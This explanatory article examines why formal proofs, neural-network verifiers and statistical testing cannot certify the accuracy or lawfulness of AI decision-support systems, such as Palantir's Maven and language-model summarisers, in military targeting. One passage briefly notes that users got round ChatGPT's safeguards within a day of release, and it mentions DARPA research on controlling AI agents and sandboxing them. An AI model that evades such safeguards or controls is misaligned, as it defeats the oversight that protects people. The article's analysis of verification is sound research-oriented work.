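# Explainability and formal guarantees for AI in safety-critical military decisions: why fairness and accuracy resist numerical verification

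## Military decision-support AI and what it means to verify it

A military decision-support system is software that gives a commander or analyst information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces have long used such software for tasks such as forecasting weather and modelling whole campaigns. More and more of it is now built with machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to data and write few of the rules themselves. This matters for safety because engineers can prove how some simple systems will behave, or calculate how large their errors will be, but have no comparable proof for most modern learned systems. Many people propose explainability, the ability to explain to a person why a system produced an output, as a substitute. Whether it can be one depends on what proofs, measurements and explanations each provide.

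### What the systems do

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) counts software as decision support when a human makes decisions based on its output. This excludes software that steers a missile in the last stretch of its flight. The paper groups the uses of decision-support software into awareness, planning and prediction. Awareness covers maps of friendly and enemy forces, alerts about ships that move oddly, and summaries of news coverage. Planning covers resupply, choosing artillery targets and a weapon for each, and drafting courses of action, which are the alternative plans a staff presents to its commander. Prediction ranges from forecasting the next failure of an engine part to giving early warning of a war.

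The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, is the best-known example of a product that combines several decision-support functions. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, describes software that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and automatically identifies possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Another component proposes which aircraft or launcher and which munition to use against each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the user can also order the strike from the same platform and then watch its effects through surveillance feeds.

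In the Reuters report, Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. That human role makes Maven a decision-support system, but a person who approves an output still needs some reason to think it is correct. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions.

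A decision is safety-critical when a mistake in it can kill or injure people or do grave damage. Examples include approving a strike and holding fire because a screen marks an incoming aircraft as friendly, but not formatting a memo. Whether software is safety-critical therefore depends on how it is used, which makes general-purpose tools hard to classify. The same language model can draft a travel request for one user and a paragraph that ends up in a target file for another.

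### Three example systems

Three systems of rising complexity make the problem concrete.

The simplest is a **radar tracker**. Two radars measure the distance to the same aircraft. Readings from the better radar scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 30 metres; for the other radar it is 40 metres. The tracker combines the two readings in a weighted average, and the engineer who wrote it made each weight proportional to one over the square of that radar's typical error. For these two radars the weights come to 0.64 and 0.36. If the better radar reads 10,000 metres and the other 10,050, the tracker reports

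0.64 × 10,000 + 0.36 × 10,050 = 10,018 metres.

If neither radar consistently errs in one direction and their errors are independent, the combined figure has a typical error of 24 metres, which is better than either radar alone. The whole system is one line of arithmetic, so anyone can work out on paper what it will do with a pair of readings.

The next system is an **image classifier**, a program that sorts pictures into classes. This one takes a small piece of a drone or satellite image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "military vehicle". When the score passes a chosen threshold, say 0.8, the software draws a box on the analyst's screen. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance that the classification is right. Maven includes such tools. Tom's Hardware describes yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones,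 produced by algorithms that Palantir or its partners trained on millions of labelled images.

The most complex is a **language-model assistant** that writes intelligence summaries. An analyst gives it forty reports about a port and asks for a one-page summary. This is also close to present practice. An unnamed source with direct knowledge of the military use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, told CBS News that it was mainly used to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise the findings and bring up relevant information faster than a human analyst could.

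### How a learned system gets its behaviour

The classifier is a long formula that turns an image into a score, and nobody wrote a description of a tank into it. A computer represents a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels as a list of 10,000 brightness values. The formula combines these values with adjustable numbers called parameters. The simplest version has one parameter per pixel. It multiplies each brightness by its parameter, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A neural network, the usual choice today, stacks many layers of such sums with a simple non-linear step between them, and can have millions or billions of parameters.

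Training sets those numbers, which start out more or less random. The training program runs the formula on an image that a person has labelled "military vehicle" and gets, say, 0.3, when the right answer was 1. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would have brought the score nearer to 1, and makes those changes. It repeats this for all the labelled images, usually many times. The resulting formula separates the training images well, using whatever regularities happened to distinguish them. If most of the tanks in the collection stood on sand and most of the lorries on tarmac, the score may depend partly on the colour of the ground.

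The origin of the data matters because the conditions in which a system is used may differ from those in which engineers built or tested it, a problem called distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. After training on Houston, it would not necessarily perform well on Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. War produces many such differences, some of them deliberate, since an enemy has good reason to make its vehicles look unlike those in the training images.

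A large language model is a very large neural network that developers train on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the model returns a probability for each token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. To turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, developers train it further on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. When the assistant summarises the forty reports, their text is part of the input and shifts the probabilities, usually towards sentences that the reports support. But this basic procedure does not check finished sentences against the reports. Engineers can add such a check, but someone must then measure the check's own errors.

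People call models like these black boxes, even though whoever holds the model can print every parameter. The parameters are hard to interpret because there are millions or billions of them, and no single one stands for "turret" or "this source is unreliable". Some systems learned from data are readable, such as a formula with five parameters or a short chain of yes-or-no questions. A model can also be opaque because a vendor or a government keeps it secret. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they lack exact information about the inner workings of the products they review.

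### Specification, verification, validation and testing

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. Validation means checking whether the system and its specification serve the real purpose in real conditions. Testing is one of several methods that can be used for either, and it involves running the system on chosen cases and comparing its outputs with those it should have produced.

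The tracker shows how a system can pass verification and still fail validation. Its specification might require that the reported distance always lie between the two readings, which an engineer can verify completely. Suppose that the two radars have picked up two different aircraft, four kilometres apart. The tracker averages the readings as specified and reports a position between them, where there is no aircraft. The verification was sound, but the system failed because its specification was based on the assumption that both readings belong to one object.

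With the classifier, the difficulty starts at the specification. "Flag every image that shows a military vehicle, and no other" is not exact in the way that the tracker's specification is. An exact version would have to define which of all possible grids of 10,000 brightness values show a military vehicle. Nobody can write that definition, and if someone could, there would be no need to train a model. In practice, engineers use a collection of labelled images instead. The assistant's specification, "state only what the reports support", is even less exact, because competent analysts can disagree about what a report supports.

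The broader a tool's job, the harder it is to establish that the tool does it. Probasco and colleagues contrast a tool that works out which areas an observer can see from a given point with early demonstrations of language-model products. The first has a narrow job with a clear right answer, while the language-model products were supposed to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to vehicles. Inadequate validation also predates machine learning. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those built on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Commanders received the results of inadequately validated models anyway.

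The words "we have checked it" can therefore cover claims of very different strength:

- A proof, or formal guarantee, establishes that a system has a stated property for every input within stated assumptions.
- A statistical bound, or statistical guarantee, limits how often a system fails, with a stated confidence, on the evidence of a sample of cases.
- An explanation gives a person an understandable account of why a system produced an output, and by itself sets no limit on how often the outputs are wrong.

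### How widely armed forces use these tools in 2026

Most of the published figures are American, but interest in these systems extends beyond the United States. Probasco and colleagues list French and Chinese products alongside the American ones, and Tom's Hardware reports that NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025.

Maven grew out of a 2017 project to label drone imagery. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that it had about 50,000 users in January and now had more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware gave a lower figure in March, "more than 20,000 active users", perhaps because "active" leaves out many account holders or because the number was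 already old. The Marine Corps widened its Maven licence from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

GenAI.mil is a portal through which staff use commercial language models such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, largely for office work. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, reported in August that over 1.7 million of its more than 3 million personnel had used it. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, cites Mazol as saying that about half a million of them use it nearly every day and that the department would extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks. A day after Mazol's remarks, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of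 people who have ever logged in, so at least one of these official figures is imprecise or out of date. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, found in June that the value of the work was still an open question.

The numbers from Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, need the most care. Stanley made the official claim that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Officials also gave a figure of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, which summarises a Defense News report, credits that to Maven, while IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* emphasises Grok. The figure of roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours is a press claim from the Washington Post, cited in Kane and Chaudhry's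 *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). According to this account, Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank the targets.

A panellist in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran* spoke of over 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance", but that number is the size of the whole campaign. Officials told Breaking Defense, in *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, only that the operation "leveraged" Maven to help plan and coordinate the strikes. Neither account shows whether the software found a given target first or displayed one that analysts had known about for years.

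None of them gives an error rate, either. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one, but the New York Times and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. A count of strikes cannot settle that dispute. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the Pentagon can evaluate AI models before deploying them, because a rule requires it to adopt new frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, within 30 days of release.

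Suppose the classifier has put a box around a truck at the edge of a village, and the assistant's summary places a missile unit there. The commander who must approve the strike would want to know whether the truck is military, how often the classifier is wrong in similar terrain, and whether it makes more mistakes with one group's vehicles than with another's. She would also want to know whether any report mentions a missile unit, and why the software produced these outputs. Which of these answers can anyone give her as a verified number?

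## Why formal proof works for simple systems and not for learned ones

The commander can get a verified number from only one of the three example systems, the radar tracker. A short calculation based on a few assumptions produces that number. The calculation also shows what any proof requires, and where the image classifier and the language-model assistant fail to meet those requirements.

### A guarantee for the radar tracker

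Take a more precise pair of radars than before. Engineers describe how widely a radar's errors scatter by their variance, which is the square of the typical error. The better radar has an error variance of 100 square metres (a typical error of 10 metres), and the other has 400 (20 metres). The tracker gives the better radar a weight w and the other 1 − w. If neither radar errs consistently in one direction and their errors are independent, the variance of the combined figure is

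w² × 100 + (1 − w)² × 400.

This is smallest when w is 0.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it comes to

0.64 × 100 + 0.04 × 400 = 80 square metres.

The typical error is the square root of 80, or about 8.9 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 95 per cent of them lie within 1.96 typical errors of zero, which here is about 17.5 metres. For a tracker reading of 10,000 metres, the engineer can therefore give an interval of 9,982.5 to 10,017.5 metres. Intervals calculated this way will contain the true distance 95 times in 100.

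That is a theorem, and it holds only if its assumptions do. Both radars must be looking at the same aircraft, neither may err consistently in one direction, their errors must be independent and normally distributed, and the two measured variances must be correct. An assumption can fail without changing how anything looks on the screen. If an enemy jammer makes the better radar read 20 metres too long, the tracker reads 16 metres too long on average, and the interval of plus or minus 17.5 metres contains the true distance only 57 per cent of the time. If the same weather disturbs both radars, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises from 80 to 112 and the interval contains the true distance about 90 per cent of the time.

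### Three conditions for a proof

Proof also works for programs much longer than one line. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, behaves as its specification requires. A kernel is the core program that controls every other program's access to memory and hardware. The seL4 code ran to about 8,700 lines and the proof to about 200,000, far more than a person could check reliably, so a computer program checked each step. Klein and colleagues also listed their assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler correctly translates C into machine instructions.

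The tracker and seL4 have three things in common, and a formal proof about any system depends on them:

- Someone can write the property down exactly.
- The mathematical model of the system and its surroundings matches the real ones closely enough.
- The check finishes with the time and computing power available.

Learned systems have trouble with all three. Researchers have made the most progress on the check, so it comes first here.

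### How to prove something about a neural network

Before 2017, dedicated tools could verify only very small networks, with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden nodes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on a system closer to real use, a prototype of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to hold its course or turn when another one comes near. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a concern given the limited memory of certified flight hardware. A set of 45 small neural networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes.

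Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and speeds vary continuously, so any number of simulations leaves some values untested.

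Because the five inputs have a physical meaning, an engineer can write properties about them. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and directly ahead. The verifier then tries to find a counterexample:

1. It writes the network as a list of equations. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0.
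2. It adds the limits on the inputs ("directly ahead") and the opposite of the property ("the advice is clear of conflict").
3. It searches for an input that satisfies everything at once. If none exists, the property holds for every input within the limits. If one exists, the engineer has a concrete case of failure.

The ReLU nodes make the search hard. For example, suppose a toy network has one input x, two hidden nodes and the output y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each node can be on (passing its value through) or off (returning 0), which gives four cases. If ReLU(x) is on and ReLU(−x) is off, x is positive and y equals x, so y is at most 1. If ReLU(x) is off and ReLU(−x) is on, x is negative and y equals x, so y is below 0. The nodes can be both on or both off only when x is 0, where y is also 0. Since y never exceeds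 1 in any of the four cases, the property holds.

Each case involves only simple arithmetic, which a standard algorithm, the simplex method, handles quickly. But the number of cases doubles with every node. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It lets the ReLU equations be temporarily false, repairs them one by one, and splits a node into its two cases only after several repairs have failed to settle it. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes settled all the others.

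They proved the "directly ahead" properties on all 42 networks they checked. A property about distant, slow intruders held on 41 of 45 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing to check, and the other four checks ran out of time. One search found a real fault, an input for which a network's advice contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

Another property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slower intruder. The networks sometimes score "clear of conflict" worst because they have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and the engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The verifier had worked correctly, but the written property did not match what the engineers wanted, even for a system with five inputs.

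A faster algorithm would not remove the difficulty entirely, because the question "does a counterexample exist?" is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and here one run of the network is enough to check an alleged counterexample. "Complete" means that a programmer can translate every other problem in the class into this one. Consider a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values which make a long list of statements true, such as "A or B or not C". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the expression

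1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + 1 − C))

equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Build one such node for each statement, force the inputs to be 0 or 1, and add up the results. The network's output reaches the number of statements only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that checked every network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This concerns the worst case, however, and real networks are often much easier.

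### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Results from an annual competition show how much easier these checks have become. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools that the organisers ran in July. Three of them settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, proving 139 and refuting 47, within a limit of 116 seconds each. In the original work, some of these checks took days or never finished.

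Most of the image benchmarks test a different kind of property, local robustness. Katz and colleagues define a network N as δ-locally robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, N gives x′ the same label as x.

The term ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single input number. Suppose the classifier gives an image a score of 0.93 for "military vehicle", and the threshold is 0.8. Robustness then means that no image within δ of this one, pixel by pixel, scores below 0.8. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a δ of 2/255 lets every pixel shift by up to two levels either way. For an image of 10,000 pixels, the number of possible images within that range has about 7,000 digits.

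A verifier covers them all at once by working with ranges. If two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and a node subtracts one from the other, the result lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The verifier carries such ranges through the network to the final score. If the lowest possible score is above 0.8, the proof is complete. Simple ranges don't capture how the values depend on one another, so they often grow too wide to complete the proof. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. The best tools in the competition combine these two steps.

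The table gives the results of the overall winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, on seven of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
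| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table has the smallest share of undecided cases, but it was tested on only 18, some of which may allow only one pixel to change. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed the small-photograph and vision-transformer benchmarks and left out cases that a basic method could prove, so the undecided shares there are higher than they would be on ordinary images. No tool proved robustness in any case for the traffic-sign networks.

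One benchmark resembles the task of drawing the yellow boxes on a Maven screen. It uses a simplified object detector and tests whether at least one box around the right object remains under every permitted change to the image. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. So for a small classifier and a small δ, the check is often feasible.

The verifiers themselves have software faults. In the main track, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, while the winner reported 123, but that benchmark contains almost no counterexamples that could expose a false claim. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check, like the one Klein and colleagues produced for seL4.

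### Language models are still out of reach

The vision transformers in the table, which share their basic design with language models, have two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of their test images correctly. GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 124 million parameters in its smallest version. Ladner and Althoff (2026) check individual layers in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* because, they state, verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise obtains certified bounds for attention, the step that mixes information between tokens, in the first two layers of GPT-2. Neither result covers the model's final output.

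Trying every input is not a feasible alternative. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and forty reports of 500 tokens each, the number of possible inputs to the assistant has about 94,000 digits. A verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers must, in the worst case, try them all. Tools that read the parameters can avoid this, as they do for images, and the paper recommends limiting the inputs to sets with a compact description. But forty intelligence reports, written by different people about a changing situation, have no such description.

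Even a perfect verifier might show that a model is not robust. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21 per cent of paraphrases that swapped a single word for a synonym. Modern models may well do better, but a verifier would probably still refute many claims that they are robust.

It is also unclear what robustness should mean for the assistant. Requiring identical output is too strict, because two good summaries of the same reports can use different words. Requiring the same meaning is closer to what an analyst wants, but then someone must define "the same meaning" for the verifier.

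### A proven label can be wrong

The classifier avoids that difficulty because its output is a single label, but a stable label can still be wrong. Suppose the classifier learned to associate sand with tanks, and gives a farmer's lorry on sandy ground a score of 0.93. A proof of robustness would then show that no small change to the pixels can bring the score below the threshold, so the classifier would also mislabel every slightly altered version of the image. A program that labels every image "military vehicle" is perfectly robust too, but it cannot distinguish military vehicles from anything else.

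Researchers therefore report two figures. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier has also proved robustness. Ladner and colleagues list one network with a standard accuracy of 83.5 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent on small photographs in ten classes, with a δ of 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes four times as large reached only 57.2 per cent standard accuracy and 35.5 per cent certified accuracy, so robustness to larger changes can substantially reduce standard accuracy.

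In both figures, "correctly" means matching the labels that people gave the test images. The proof doesn't check those labels, and analysts may dispute some of them. A new image from a drone over the village has no label, so a verifier can prove at most that the classifier's output for it is stable.

The permitted changes are also very small compared with those in the field. In the benchmark with the moving camera, typical movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in half a millionth of a second. Its next picture of the same truck, from a slightly different angle and with the shadow in a new place, lies far outside the region the proof covers.

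### Why no formula defines a military objective

The commander needs a different guarantee, that every object the classifier flags is a lawful target. To prove this, an engineer would first have to write "lawful target" as a formula over pixels. This difficulty is called the specification gap, and faster computers do not solve it.

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. Purpose and advantage depend on what the enemy intends and what the commander is trying to achieve, so they do not appear in a photograph.

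The rule for people is harder still. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The 2009 guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross treats a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front as taking a direct part, but not one who drives it from a factory to a port. The two trucks can look identical from above. A classifier is a function, so it must give identical images the same label, and it will be wrong about one of the drivers. This holds for every formula over the pixels.

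Giving the software more than pixels, such as the truck's route or an intercepted order, helps, and human analysts work in the same way. But the software still cannot tell a lawful target from an unlawful one when the extra data fit both. Somebody must also decide how much evidence of purpose is enough, which the law leaves to judgement in the circumstances.

The assistant has a similar gap, because analysts can disagree about what a report supports, and a formula would have to encode one of their answers. For example, a source's statement that he "heard trucks near the pier at night" probably supports "vehicle movements at the port", but it is less clear whether it supports "covert resupply".

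Engineers can write and prove narrower rules. For example, a few lines of ordinary code between the classifier and the screen can enforce the rule "never recommend a strike within 500 metres of a location on the no-strike list". For the assistant, a rule could be "every grid reference in the summary also appears in one of the reports". Such rules are useful because they hold however badly the learned part performs. But a hospital that opened last week may be missing from the list, and a correct grid reference can end up next to the wrong unit. Some notions of fairness can also be written as formulas that a verifier could check, though people must first agree on which notion they want.

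### Modelling the world outside the software

Proof also needs a faithful model of the system and its surroundings. A neural network is itself unusually easy to model, because anyone who has its parameters has a complete description of it, apart from rounding. Verifiers usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them, so results can differ in cases very close to the threshold. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee their results for this reason, and the competition's organisers still had to write special rules for these borderline cases.

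The surroundings are much harder to describe mathematically. To prove that the classifier recognises a certain vehicle in all weathers, an engineer would need a mathematical description of every image the vehicle could produce, including through dust and smoke and under any netting the enemy uses. No such description exists, so some researchers use a second neural network in its place. One benchmark in the competition concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A generator network, trained to imitate the camera, turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for changes in the environment, into an artificial picture, and the controller acts on that picture. Because the combined system has only four inputs, several tools were able to settle all 60 cases, proving 59 of them. But the proofs cover only the generator's pictures, and engineers would still have to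 test whether real ones look the same.

Even modest changes in the surroundings can reduce a learned system's accuracy. The most accurate traffic-sign network in the competition was trained on German road signs and labelled 96 per cent of German test images correctly. It labelled only 82 per cent correctly on Chinese signs of the same types, although nobody had altered those signs to cause errors.

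The assistant's surroundings include the people who write the reports, some of whom are mistaken and some of whom may be lying. The assistant also changes. A proof about a neural network holds for one set of parameters, and the Pentagon's own rule requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, so engineers would have to repeat any such proof for each new model.

A statistical guarantee has its own limits, but it requires less than a proof because a sample of labelled cases can replace both the formula and the model of the world.

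### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers think the field should tackle these obstacles directly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calls for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee needs three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its environment, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides auditable evidence that the system meets the specification within the world model. The strongest form of guarantee is a proof that covers all inputs. Weaker forms are an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

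Dalrymple and colleagues make a good case against relying on tests alone. Testers can miss a serious flaw, especially if an adversary is better than they are at finding dangerous inputs. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

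They concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications. The world model should handle uncertainty and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The guarantee covers the whole system of AI, software and hardware, so the plan does not depend on verifying every parameter, and an unproven network could in principle sit behind a proven filter.

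Critics mainly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs about AI in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of what happens, over short periods. The tracker gives this objection some support, because its world model is about as simple as such models get and a single jammer still makes it wrong. Supporters can answer that a cautious model could account for the jammer by allowing for a large error in either radar. That works, but it widens the interval, and a guarantee that allows for everything an enemy might do may be too loose to act on.

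How far the proposal could go probably depends on the task. Scheduling resupply flights so that no two aircraft come too close has a clear specification and well-understood physics. A guarantee that a target list contains no civilian objects would need a formal account of military advantage and a model of the enemy's intentions, and nobody has either.

### What DARPA has set out to guarantee

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding work on the same problem. When it opened its programme on generative AI, it acknowledged in *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) that a chatbot's answer is not guaranteed to be right and that slightly rewording the question can change the answer completely.

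The programme's hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. Its call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ, 2024), covers three levels: single problems, classes of problems, and the choice of model design for a class. For single problems, the method must use some test results to predict the score on untested problems to within 5 per cent. Success would be valuable, but a commander would still know only how often the assistant tends to be right about ports, not whether there is a missile unit at this one.

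AIQ has two 18-month phases. Budgets assumed a January 2025 start, so the first phase should have ended around July 2026. DARPA's programme page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, sets out the hypothesis but lists no results.

CLARA, a newer programme, seeks to change how engineers build the system by combining machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. Automated reasoning derives conclusions from written rules by logical steps that a person or program can check. Possible applications include planning courses of action. Proposals were due in April 2026 and the first phase lasts 15 months, so it cannot end before the summer of 2027. Even if CLARA succeeds, correct reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion if it starts from false information. For example,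 if a neural network reports a missile unit that is not there, the system could apply every rule correctly and still plan a strike on it.

DARPA runs AI Forge, a partnership between universities, AI companies and government, with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, covers making models understandable, keeping them under control, and protecting them from attack. It poses research questions and reports no results. The agenda mostly calls for "verifiable evidence" rather than proof, and it calls for tests that predict an AI agent's real performance well enough to support a wider argument for deploying it.

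The agenda does call for something close to a proof in places: "provably secure" rules for how groups of AI agents coordinate, and a "provably secure" sandbox, which is a closed environment that limits what an agent can do. An engineer can write down exactly which files an agent may open and which networks it may reach, without defining a military objective.

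## What testing can guarantee statistically

A tester can count how often the classifier is wrong without a formula for "military vehicle". She draws a sample of images, has people label them, and compares their labels with the software's. From the number of mistakes, she can calculate a statistical guarantee. This doesn't require the parameters, so the method is the same for a classifier and a language model. The sample must resemble the cases the system will handle in use, and the lower the failure rate she wants to claim, the larger the sample must be.

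### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all cases, and the tester tries it on n cases picked independently and at random. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If she sees no failures, she asks how large p could be before such a clean run became implausible. Taking 5 per cent as the limit of plausibility, she solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

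Natural logarithms turn this into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5 per cent.

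Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100. A claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one of those 30,000 trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the tester would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the original claim.

Learned systems seldom get through hundreds of hard cases without a mistake, but the tester can still calculate an upper limit on the error rate. If the classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong, the observed rate is 5 per cent and the upper limit is a little over 6 per cent. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how often people use the tool. The Iran campaign struck about 13,000 targets. That many recommendations would include about 130 mistakes at an error rate of 1 in 100, and one or two at a rate of 1 in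 10,000.

It is easy to overlook the requirement that trials be independent. A drone that films one truck produces thousands of nearly identical frames, and the classifier will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. If 30,000 frames show only 300 different vehicles, the tester has about 300 independent trials, and her upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 100.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

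Civil aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support a claim that a system meets that standard. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 set out this limit for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also considered a common workaround, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a vote among the outputs. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in a million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that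 the versions fail independently would take as much testing as proving the original claim. The same problem applies to two classifiers trained on the same images.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record entitles people to believe about the future. Someone who starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should put the chance of another s clean hours at

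t / (t + s).

After a year without a failure, the chance of another failure-free year is therefore only one half. Anyone who claims a much higher chance is relying on other evidence, such as a proof or long experience with similar systems.

Few decision-support tools need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. An analyst who checks every object a classifier marks may find it useful even if it is wrong once in 20 images. The limits of testing matter when a vendor or an official claims that a tool will practically never recommend an unlawful target, because no feasible number of trials could support that claim.

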